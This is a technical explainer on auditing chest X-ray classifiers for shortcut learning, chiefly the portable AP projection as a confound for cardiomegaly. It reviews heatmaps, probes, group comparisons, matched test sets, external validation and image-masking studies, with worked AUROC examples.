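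*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. With portable films, however, the cue is already known. When users already suspect a cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise them to make heatmaps of images that contain it, for the class they think it favours. An auditor would therefore make heatmaps for the cardiomegaly score on portable films, and should include films with normal hearts.

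### Good maps and good models

A heatmap that highlights the right anatomy is a poor guide to how a model will perform when the shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* with two planted correlations. For cardiomegaly, they drew 90 per cent of the diseased training films from PadChest and 10 per cent from the NIH, then reversed the proportions in the test set. For pneumonia, they took 90 per cent of the diseased training films from one projection, AP or PA, and again reversed the proportions for testing.

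An ordinary network's AUROC for cardiomegaly was 0.93 when neither training nor test films had such a correlation and 0.70 when the correlation was reversed in the test films. For pneumonia it fell from 0.76 to 0.20, far below chance. If the proportions among healthy films mirrored those among diseased films, a model that used only the hospital or only the projection would score 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.10 on the reversed films. The pneumonia network scored close to that, while the cardiomegaly network must have relied substantially on the heart or something else that still predicted the disease after the reversal. This is consistent with Zech's impression that pneumonia models rely more on such cues, although the cue also differed between the two tasks.

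Viviano and colleagues then trained networks with several methods meant to discourage them from using pixels outside a marked region. They measured the overlap between each network's gradient map and that region by dividing the area the two shared by the area covered by at least one of them.

| Training method | Cardiomegaly: AUROC | Cardiomegaly: map overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
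|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Keep activations similar with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

All the figures are for the reversed test films. In the pneumonia task, heatmaps were a poor guide for choosing between the networks. The best maps came from a network that ranked films no better than chance, and the network with the highest AUROC had slightly worse maps than the one with ordinary training.

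For cardiomegaly, the marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the film, not an outline of the heart, so a high overlap means only that the map stayed away from the edges. The researchers also caution that they used small samples and extreme correlations. Still, when they planted the correlation with projection, their average maps showed the network putting more weight on the shoulders and abdomen. An auditor might have noticed this change by comparing the maps with those from a second network trained without the correlation.

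### Why the projection may leave no spot

The printed word PORTABLE occupies one part of the film, while the projection affects the whole image. Zech and colleagues found that cues to the hospital system were also widely spread. They trained a network to identify the hospital system and mapped 100 NIH films, dividing each into 49 cells. On average, 35.7 cells per film were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty, with a range of 21 to 49. Side markers were especially influential, but the network could identify the hospital system without them.

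Zech and colleagues had to subtract the map's mean from every cell to make the markers visible. This removes evidence spread evenly across the film, which is the kind a projection might supply. In the earlier worked example, an AP projection adds 0.35 to the log-odds of cardiomegaly. If the network collects this evidence evenly from the whole film, every cell's $Y$ rises by 0.35, and so do the film's log-odds. After the subtraction, the map is identical to one from a network that ignores the projection. Without the subtraction, Zech's version of the heatmap would show a faint tint everywhere, since a cell at the 2.5 per cent baseline would rise only to 3.5 per cent. A single cell would need an extra 17 units of log-odds to have the same effect on the score, which would be easy to see on the map.

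Magnification is hard to detect with a heatmap for a different reason. It changes the size of the heart on the film, so a model that mistakes a magnified normal heart for an enlarged one will produce a map centred on the heart, just as a correct model would. Chapagai and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method closely related to Zech's, to check where the map peaked in a DenseNet121 trained on NIH films. For cardiomegaly, the peak lay inside the radiologist's box in 96.4 per cent of the annotated NIH cases. At that rate, a reader could hardly tell from a heatmap whether a model allows for the projection.

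With the threshold its developers had tuned on NIH data, the same network found only 13.6 per cent of the cardiomegaly cases in CheXpert films from Stanford, compared with 40.9 per cent at the NIH. Most of the 202 Stanford films with a recorded view were AP, but magnification is unlikely to explain the drop, because wider heart shadows should have produced more positive results. The AUROC for cardiomegaly remained above 0.82, so the network's ranking of films transferred better than its threshold.

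Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether maps could help detect individual errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, relative to the area the chest covers, and added this measure to a detector based on the model's confidence. Across two networks, three sites and 12 findings, this never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For the DenseNet121, maps concentrated on the chest were more common among correct positive results in a Vietnamese dataset, but slightly more common among incorrect ones at the NIH.

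Combining heatmaps from many films may show some of what a single heatmap misses. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divide each film into blocks, rank the blocks by their average weight in the heatmap and take each block's median rank over the whole test set. They do this for the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's ranking than the balanced model's ranking is, they treat that as a sign of a shortcut. They report that the method responds to the strength of the association and can distinguish local cues from diffuse ones.

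Achara and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment concerned sex and fluid around the lungs. The comparison would be harder to interpret for projection and cardiomegaly, because heart width is informative about both. A cardiomegaly model might rank the same blocks highly as a projection model simply because both rely on heart width. The balanced model is meant to account for that overlap, but the evidence is still a correlation between maps, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge.

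### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe avoids the question of location. The auditor freezes the network, passes films through it and records the activations at some layer. A simple classifier then learns to predict a property of the film from those activations:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v \cdot a + c)}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and the auditor fits only the probe's weights $v$ and constant $c$. To test whether the layer encodes the projection, the auditor would train the probe on AP and PA labels and calculate its AUROC on films from other patients. A high AUROC means that the auditor can recover the projection from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A low AUROC is less conclusive, since the layer may encode the projection in a more complicated form.

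Probes can also predict the disease itself at successive layers, to show where in the network a diagnosis forms. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies this to networks trained on CheXpert films with artificial cues. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) write in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* that those networks picked up noise spread across the film in their early layers and small squares in their later ones.

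Pedersen and colleagues looked for similar patterns with real cues. They froze the image network of MedCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on chest films and medical text. They then attached a probe to each of the network's 16 blocks and another to its final averaged output. One set of probes learned to predict cardiomegaly from 69,122 PadChest films. At each block, the researchers measured the probe's confidence, defined as the distance of its score from 0.5, and compared it between films taken on equipment from two manufacturers.

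The final probe had an AUROC of 0.905 for cardiomegaly on 21,770 test films. It was 0.917 on films from Imaging Dynamics machines and 0.893 on films from Philips machines. Confidence rose between blocks 4 and 6 and again at block 13 for both makers, on films with and without cardiomegaly, but all four curves stayed low. Pedersen and colleagues did not consider this a shortcut pattern.

Their counts suggest that recognising the maker would have helped the network little with cardiomegaly, which appeared on 8.7 per cent of the Imaging Dynamics training films and 9.3 per cent of the Philips films. The maker alone would predict it with an AUROC of only about 0.51. For a collapsed lung, 219 of the 248 positive training films came from Philips machines, which gives an AUROC of 0.69 from the maker alone. Confidence did spike early for this condition, at block 3, as it had with artificial noise.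 But the test set had only four positive films from Imaging Dynamics machines, and those machines also print an "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the cue was diffuse or local.

The cardiomegaly scores were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual frequency of the disease. If average confidence was no higher than 0.28, the average score must have been at least 0.22, although only 8.6 per cent of the test films had cardiomegaly. Poor calibration like this need not come from a shortcut, and it affected films from both makers about equally.

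The study doesn't show whether MedCLIP uses the projection. Pedersen and colleagues kept PA films and both upright and lying AP films, but they compared groups only by sex and equipment maker. They also trained the probes to predict disease, so the results don't show whether the projection can be read from the network's features. Training extra probes on the same frozen network to predict the PadChest view labels could test that.

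### From encoding to use

Even a perfect projection probe can't establish whether the model uses the projection to diagnose cardiomegaly. Suppose the last layer has two activations, $a_1$ for the size of the heart and $a_2$ for the projection (1 for AP, 0 for PA). A probe can read the projection from $a_2$ with an AUROC of 1, however the model computes the diagnosis. If the cardiomegaly log-odds is $2a_1 - 3$, the diagnosis does not depend on $a_2$. If it is $2a_1 + 0.35a_2 - 3$, the log-odds is 0.35 higher for an AP film than for a PA film with the same heart activation.

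Real activations rarely separate projection from heart size cleanly. Because the projection affects how much the heart is magnified, a probe may detect the projection partly from activations that measure heart size. The probe could then detect the projection even if the network had learned nothing else about how the film was made.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a test that goes further than a probe by changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute and observing whether its errors change too. They define a shortcut more narrowly than usual, requiring that the attribute make the errors less fair without much improving performance.

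Most of their experiments concern age and fluid around the lungs. The network has a shared body that extracts features and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. At each training step, the shared weights $\theta$ change according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, each $L$ is a loss and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the body to encode age more strongly. A negative $\lambda$ pushes it to discard age, and zero gives ordinary training for the disease. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of $\lambda$ with five random starts each, for 125 networks per experiment.

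They then froze each network and trained a linear predictor of age on its last features. A larger error means that less age information remains. An ordinary network gave an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 for a network trained to predict age directly and 13.6 for guessing the average age every time. To measure unfairness, they fitted curves for how the true and false positive rates changed with the patient's age. They then calculated the rank correlation between age error and unfairness across the networks. A negative correlation means that networks with less age information tended to be fairer, and they take this as the sign of a shortcut.

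| NIH training films | Age gap between patients with and without the disease | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased by dropping selected films | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced by dropping selected films | About zero | +0.12, not significant |

Among networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6 per cent per decade of age in those trained on balanced films and by 47 per cent in those trained on biased films. The two groups encoded age about equally well, so a probe would not have distinguished them.

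Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut in a cardiomegaly model trained on CheXpert. Networks that encoded race (recorded as Black or white) more strongly had less equal error rates (correlation 0.47). Some networks were fairer than the ordinary one without being less accurate. In a skin model, the evidence for a shortcut was weaker. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model encoded age and made acne errors that varied with age. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on those errors (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), though a weak shortcut remains possible.

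The test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. It evaluates a training procedure rather than a single trained network, so an auditor needs the training data and enough computing power to train dozens of networks. If varying $\lambda$ does not change the encoding over a wide range, the correlation is unreliable.

Brown and colleagues did not try the test on projection, but replacing the age output with one for AP or PA would be straightforward. The auditor would then track how the differences in sensitivity and false alarms between AP and PA films change as the network loses information about the projection. The change matters because magnification makes some difference likely even in a network that does not use the projection. False alarms on AP films should become less common if the network had used AP as a sign of illness, and more common if it had used the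 projection to correct for magnification. In the second case, removing the information would have made the model worse.

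## Measuring reliance by comparing groups of films

An auditor can roughly estimate how much a model's diagnoses depend on the projection by comparing its results on different groups of films. Neither a heatmap nor a probe gives such an estimate. The comparison needs only a score, a label and a projection for each film, so it also works on a commercial product whose developer keeps the network secret.

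### Splitting the test set by projection

The auditor runs the model on films from patients who were not in the training data. For each projection, the auditor calculates the AUROC, the sensitivity (the share of films with cardiomegaly that the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of films without it that the model flags). Sensitivity and false positive rate depend on the threshold for flagging a film, so the auditor should use the threshold that the hospital uses.

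A within-view AUROC is calculated on films from a single projection. Suppose a test set has 1,000 portable films, 200 of them with cardiomegaly, and 1,000 standard PA films, 50 of them with cardiomegaly. Matching each of the 250 films with cardiomegaly to each of the 1,750 without it gives 437,500 pairs. A model that uses only the projection gives every portable film the same high score and every standard film the same low score.

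| Film with cardiomegaly | Film without it | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Standard | 200 × 950 = 190,000 | Won |
| Standard | Portable | 50 × 800 = 40,000 | Lost |
| Portable | Portable | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | Tied |
| Standard | Standard | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | Tied |

The 207,500 ties each count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (190,000 + 103,750) / 437,500, or 0.67. Within either projection, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

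Real models usually also use some evidence from the heart, which makes the shortcut harder to see. The next table compares a model that uses only the heart with one that adds the correct log-odds for the projection. It uses the same test set and normally distributed heart evidence as the earlier example of a model that flags films scoring above 0.3, and it does not account for magnification.

| | Heart only | Heart and projection |
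|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Within-view AUROC, either projection | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity, portable films | 67% | 77% |
| Sensitivity, standard films | 67% | 48% |
| False positive rate, portable films | 6% | 10% |
| False positive rate, standard films | 6% | 2% |

The pooled AUROC barely changes. The within-view AUROC does not change at all, because adding the same amount to the log-odds of every portable film keeps those films in the same order. A within-view AUROC measures how well a model ranks films that share a projection, so a model can score well on it and still rely on the projection. In this example, the sensitivities and false positive rates reveal the shortcut.

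In the 40,000 pairs that compare a standard film with cardiomegaly to a portable film without it, the heart-only model ranks 92 per cent correctly and the other model 81 per cent. The pooled AUROC hides this loss because those pairs make up only 9 per cent of the total.

Small groups give imprecise estimates. With only 50 standard films showing cardiomegaly, a sensitivity of 48 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 34 to 62 per cent. Repeated films from the same patients widen the interval further, so the auditor should calculate it by resampling patients rather than films.

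### Aligned and association-broken cases

The same results can be regrouped into aligned cases (portable films with cardiomegaly and standard films without it) and association-broken cases (portable films without cardiomegaly and standard films with it). This split exposed the shortcut in the PadChest experiment in *Stable but Wrong*.

That experiment had similar numbers of diseased and normal films in each group, but an ordinary test set does not. In the example above, 800 of the 850 broken cases have no cardiomegaly, compared with 950 of the 1,150 aligned ones. The heart-only model is right on 92 per cent of the broken cases and 89 per cent of the aligned ones because it does better on films without the disease. An auditor who compared those accuracies could therefore miss a modest shortcut.

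Averaging the accuracy on diseased films and the accuracy on healthy films removes the problem. The heart-only model then gets 81 per cent in both groups, while the model that uses the projection gets 87 per cent on aligned cases and 69 per cent on broken ones. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in comparisons between demographic groups, where an apparent gap may come from the mix of cases rather than the model. Its remedy is to sample the same combinations of finding and label for every group.

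A gap in error rates between aligned and broken cases shows that errors depend on the projection, but it can't show whether the model treats a portable film as a sign of illness or fails to allow for magnification.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best measurements of this kind concern chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Like the word PORTABLE, a drain reflects what the hospital did for the patient.

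In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet121 trained on NIH films and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set for drains, and 80 per cent had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

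These figures are not quite consistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same healthy films, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, or about 0.91. It would be 0.87 only if about 59 per cent of the cases had drains. The main finding still holds, because the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 is large.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, built test sets for this comparison, each with 300 films showing a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. In one set all the pneumothorax films showed a drain, in another none did, and in a mixed set half did. They trained networks on between 4,000 and 24,000 films, all from CheXpert, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH films.

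| Training films | Test films | Mixed | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, 24,000 (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, 24,000 (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

More training films raised the AUROCs without removing the gap. On CheXpert films it was 0.10 with 4,000 training films and 0.08 with 24,000.

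Neither study rules out that pneumothoraces without drains are harder to see. Small ones are easy to miss, and doctors may leave them to heal without a drain. The missing evidence is how a drain affects the score of a film without a pneumothorax, the association-broken case.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used 972 CheXpert films labelled for chest drains, some with a pneumothorax and some without. In both groups, the network's scores were higher when a drain was present. The size of the pneumothorax cannot explain the difference among films that have none. Some other difference between patients with and without drains could still explain it, but it would have to look like a pneumothorax on the film.

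The drains also explained much of the difference in AUROC between men and women. In CheXpert, about half of the pneumothorax films showed a drain for both sexes, but among films without a pneumothorax the share was 23.0 per cent for men and 14.7 per cent for women. A model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, by the two-group formula from the audit. When Olesen and colleagues gave the male and female test groups the same share of films with drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. A gap between AP and PA films could have a similarly indirect cause, such as more tubes or monitor leads in one group.

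The drain labels are a weakness in this work. Two data science students without medical imaging experience labelled the CheXpert films for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, and discarded films they could not agree on. Olesen and colleagues, who reused some of these labels, warn that the remaining films may not be representative.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

An auditor can split films by projection only if someone recorded the projection. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison misses acquisition differences that no clinical record contains.

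Clustering can get round this problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax films by their activations in the network. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of films in the group with the most errors and 84 per cent in the group with the fewest. This comparison would have drawn attention to the drains even if the radiologist had not.

Olesen and colleagues used a more elaborate version to find a cue they had not expected. They clustered films with and without atelectasis separately, picked out the best and worst clusters by the average squared difference between score and label, and examined 100 films from each. Among films without atelectasis, heart monitor leads appeared in 95 per cent of those sampled from the worst cluster and 10 per cent of those from the best. Among films with atelectasis the pattern reversed, with leads in 50 per cent of the worst and 99 per cent of the best.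 One would expect this if the network used the leads as a sign of disease. The researchers, who were not radiologists, labelled the leads themselves, but monitor leads are fairly easy to recognise.

Monitor leads are common at the bedside, so the same method might reveal a portable shortcut in a dataset that doesn't record the view. But it could miss the shortcut if films that differ in acquisition don't form separate clusters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that this may happen because training encourages networks to discard nuisance variables.

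### Matched test sets

Splitting the films by projection controls only for projection. Patients with portable films also tend to differ from other patients in age, ward and machine, and splitting by all of these leaves very few films in each group. Matching needs fewer films to control for the same variables. For every film with the disease, the auditor picks a film without it that is as similar as possible in everything else on record.

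If the auditor in the worked example matched only on projection, the test set would contain the 250 films with cardiomegaly, 200 portable films without it and 50 standard films without it. A model that used only the projection would then have a pooled AUROC of exactly 0.5, but 1,500 films would go unused.

Badgeley and colleagues matched on many variables in their hip fracture study. They kept all 207 films with fractures from a test set of 5,970 and chose roughly one control film for each, taking the closest available match and never using a control twice. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For example, the score for scanner is 0 if both patients were X-rayed on the same one, and the score for age is the difference between the patients' ages divided by the range of ages in the data.

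| How the controls were chosen | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner, department and priority | 0.52 |

Matching on age and sex made almost no difference, so an auditor who matched only on those would have found nothing wrong. Badgeley and colleagues note that matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rate on the two most-used scanners, so the hospital variables may account for some of the fall to 0.67.

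The last result, no better than chance, comes from an unusually weak model. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to only the first ten axes of variation in their network's features. Those axes mostly reflected the scanner, so the classifier had little information about the bone. A network trained from start to finish on X-rays would probably keep more of its performance. The model by Gale and colleagues, which still performed well after matching, first cropped the film to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution.

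Matching can also be too strict. If an auditor matched cardiomegaly films to controls on a diagnosis of heart failure, many of the controls would have hearts close to the size threshold, and the AUROC would fall even for a model that used only the heart. Projection, machine, age and sex are safer variables to match on. Adding them in stages, as Badgeley and colleagues did, helps show at which stage the AUROC falls.

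### Training and testing across hospitals

Many developers test a model on films from a hospital that contributed no training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of the pneumonia study described earlier. They used 158,323 frontal films, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai but only 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Part of the difference arose because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia that the radiologist mentioned only as a possibility.

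The researchers trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. The table gives their AUROCs for pneumonia.

| Training films | NIH test films | Mount Sinai test films | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but no more than 0.805 within either hospital system. The gap arises as in the pair-counting example, with hospitals in place of projections. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

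If the test films had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 73 per cent of the pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it. For the combined AUROC to reach 0.931, the network must have ranked the Mount Sinai film higher in nearly all of those pairs. It could easily have done so by recognising the hospital. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95 per cent of NIH films, 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai films and 95.6 per cent of Indiana films.

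The drop in AUROC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana showed that the higher figure was inflated, but 0.815 was still the highest of the three networks there. Someone choosing between them by external performance would have picked the network with the clearest hospital shortcut. That choice may have been right, since the network had also been trained on the most varied films. The Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95 per cent interval for the 0.815 figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

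The experiment with engineered pneumonia rates is a cleaner comparison. When the two hospital systems had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana (AUROC 0.732) as on new films from those systems. When nearly all the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, the AUROC was the highest of any mix internally and the lowest in Indiana, at 0.641. The other three uneven mixes gave Indiana AUROCs between 0.650 and 0.703. The gap between internal and external results was significant for all four uneven mixes. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the networks worse in Indiana, since the intervals there are wide and overlap.

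### What an external test can miss

The external test worked because knowing that a film came from Mount Sinai was useless in Indiana. The association between portable films and serious illness, however, holds at other hospitals too. Suppose a second hospital has 600 portable films, 25 per cent of them with cardiomegaly, and 1,400 standard films, 6 per cent of them with cardiomegaly. The model that uses only the projection has an AUROC of 0.69 there, compared with 0.67 at the first hospital, so an external validation study would report that it generalises well.

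Zech and colleagues recognized this risk, suggesting that a pneumonia network could learn to score portable films higher, and that models using such confounders "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". They did not test this, and their data were poorly suited to testing it, because most of the Mount Sinai films were portable while all the Indiana films came from outpatients, who rarely need a bedside X-ray. If the external set has almost no portable films, the AUROC there is close to a within-view AUROC for standard films. The model gains nothing from the shortcut on that set, which also lacks the portable films on which the model would raise false alarms.

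The drain results are direct evidence that a shortcut can persist when a model is tested on films from another hospital. The networks that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on Stanford films did worse overall on NIH films, but the advantage from drains was larger there (0.16, against 0.08 on Stanford films). From the drop in overall AUROC, an auditor could have inferred that something had changed between the hospitals, but not that the networks still relied on drains. The same paper cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on COVID-19, in which networks used the patient's position as a shortcut and testing on external data was not enough to establish that a model was reliable.

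A model's performance can also drop on external films without any shortcut of this kind. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19, using 300 films from one model of Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. Because all the films came from the same type of machine, the network could not have learned to associate one machine with more disease. They then tested it on sets of 94 films, half with COVID-19.

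Moving to a second hospital with the same Fujifilm model lowered the AUROC by 0.098. At that hospital, switching to a Carestream machine, which processes images differently, lowered it by another 0.091. Switching from Carestream to a General Electric machine lowered it by another 0.146, leaving the network at chance. The researchers attribute the last drop to the way the General Electric detector converts X-ray exposure into pixel values, though its image processing also differs. The exact losses are uncertain because the test sets are small, but a network can clearly fail on a new machine just because the pixels differ from those in its training images. Since mobile and fixed machines often come from different manufacturers, a network could fail in the same way between portable and standard films within one hospital.

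A pooled AUROC from the external hospital has the same weakness as a pooled internal one. The remedy is to report AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate separately for portable and standard films there too.

### Results by view for recent models and products

Some researchers have started to report results by view, though seldom for cardiomegaly. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested a COVID-19 network on 5,893 patients in Chicago. The AUROC was 0.68 for the 4,165 patients with portable films, 0.69 for the 1,728 X-rayed on fixed units and 0.67 overall.

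The pooled figure is no higher than the separate ones, so recognising the type of machine did not help this network rank patients. It could have helped only a little, because COVID-19 was slightly less common on portable films (11.3 against 15.0 per cent) and the type of machine alone would have given an AUROC of 0.54. The researchers had also cropped the films to the lungs, which removes many printed markers.

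Commercial products show larger differences. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) compared two unnamed products on 1,378 PA films and 329 portable AP films from a hospital in Ankara. Every patient had a CT scan within 14 days, or within 2 days for findings that change quickly. Radiologists used the scan to confirm each abnormality, then checked whether it was visible on the film. In the table, airspace disease covers fluid in the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and other opacities.

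| Measure | Product | PA films | Portable AP films |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, airspace disease | A | 5.2% | 17.9% |
| False positive rate, airspace disease | B | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | A | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | B | 72.3% | 44.7% |

Both products raised more than twice as many false alarms for airspace disease on portable films. This could happen if a model used the fact that a film was portable as a sign of illness, or if it mistook the haze on a poor film for disease. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the lower technical quality of bedside films, magnification and poor positioning, which also affect human readers.

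Product B's results for pleural effusion suggest that it did not rely on a simple shortcut. If it had raised its effusion score for portable films, its sensitivity on those films should have risen, but sensitivity fell by more than 27 points. A more likely reason for the drop is that fluid spreads out behind the lungs when a patient lies down and becomes harder to see.

Product A's results are more ambiguous. Its sensitivity for effusion held up on portable films, but its accuracy fell from 86.8 to 78.0 per cent. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a model leaves unflagged), so the false positive rate must have been below 13.2 per cent on PA films and above 22 per cent on portable ones. The product may have raised its score for portable films, or it may have responded readily to any haze at the base of the lungs. Either could explain why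 it kept its sensitivity on worse films but raised more false alarms.

Some products do not accept every projection. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2023), a news release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Danish comparison of four products on 2,040 films, in which only three could analyse AP films for pleural effusion. An auditor should therefore check which films each product scored before comparing results by view.

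Lower performance on AP films is weak evidence of a shortcut, even when the difference is large. Patients who get AP films are sicker and may have several conditions that overlap on the film. Radiologists may also label bedside films less reliably, and if the training data contained few AP films, the model had less chance to learn from them. In the worked example, if poorer images reduced the distance between the average heart evidence for diseased and healthy patients by a quarter, the heart-only model's AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.86 on portable films, even though that model doesn't use the projection.

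For cardiomegaly, a more informative comparison would hold the heart's appearance constant. Portable films and AP films from a fixed machine share the AP geometry, so the auditor could compare the model's scores for films from each group with similar cardiothoracic ratios. If the portable films still scored higher, the model would probably be responding to something about bedside care, though that could be a breathing tube or a monitor lead instead of the word PORTABLE.

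## Testing reliance by altering the image

Comparing groups can show that a cardiomegaly model flags too many AP films and misses too many cases on PA films, but not whether the model uses the projection as a sign of illness or fails to correct for magnification.

The two models can produce identical results. In the earlier test set of 1,000 portable and 1,000 standard films, the model that used the projection added 1.56 to the log-odds of every portable film relative to a standard one. Suppose a second model uses only the cardiothoracic ratio, which averages 0.10 higher in patients with enlarged hearts and has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The correct weight for the ratio is 0.10/0.05², or 40, so each rise of 0.01 adds 0.4 to the log-odds. If magnification raises the ratio by 0.039 on every portable film, the second model also adds 1.56 to those films' log-odds. With a suitable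 threshold, it would match the first model's sensitivity and false positive rate on each kind of film. The film studies found rises of about this size or larger for patients lying down.

*DDxBasis* (2026) reports a group comparison that leaves this doubt. The researchers calculated the AUROC for separating diseased films in the projection where a disease was rare from healthy films in the projection where it was common. They then subtracted this from the AUROC for the opposite pairing. The gap for a chest film classifier was 0.225 (95 per cent interval 0.210 to 0.242), and they concluded that the classifier relied on the view. They may be right, but the ratio-only model above would have a gap of 0.17 on this test (0.98 against 0.81) without using any sign of the projection except the wider shadow.

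An auditor can change one thing in a film, keep the rest the same, and run both versions through the model. Because both versions show the same patient, differences in illness, age or ward can't explain a change in the score.

### Four tests and their predictions

| Test | Model that uses only the heart's shadow | Model that also treats AP as a sign of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the heart, then compare AP films with PA films | Scores no longer depend on the projection | AP films still score higher |
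| Give a PA film the markers and borders of a portable film | Score unchanged | Score rises |
| Shrink the heart on AP films to undo the magnification | The excess on AP films disappears | Part of the excess remains |
| Compare AP and PA films of one patient | AP film scores higher, by as much as the wider shadow explains | AP film scores higher by more than that |

The last test is the closest to clinical practice, but it can't distinguish the two models by itself because both predict a higher score on the AP film. Interpreting it requires an estimate of how much the wider heart shadow raises the score, which the resized-heart test can provide.

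### Hiding the heart

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested how well networks classify films without the diagnostic region. They used 93,203 frontal films from PadChest, with lung outlines drawn by a computer program, and trained networks to detect cardiomegaly and four lung conditions. One set was trained on complete films. The others were trained on films with the lungs blacked out, the whole rectangle enclosing the lungs blacked out, only the lungs visible, or only the rectangle visible.

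For cardiomegaly, the rectangular mask is the relevant one because it removes both the heart and its outline. Blacking out the lungs leaves the heart visible between them, and showing only the lungs leaves a heart-shaped gap.

Every network did well on films masked the same way as its training films. For pneumonia, even the networks trained without the rectangle had an AUROC of at least 0.74. A baseline that predicted each condition from the patient's birth year and sex and the film's projection had an AUROC of 0.77 for cardiomegaly and less for the other four conditions. The researchers report that the networks beat this baseline, so the outer strip of a film seems to hold a lot of information about the cardiomegaly label.

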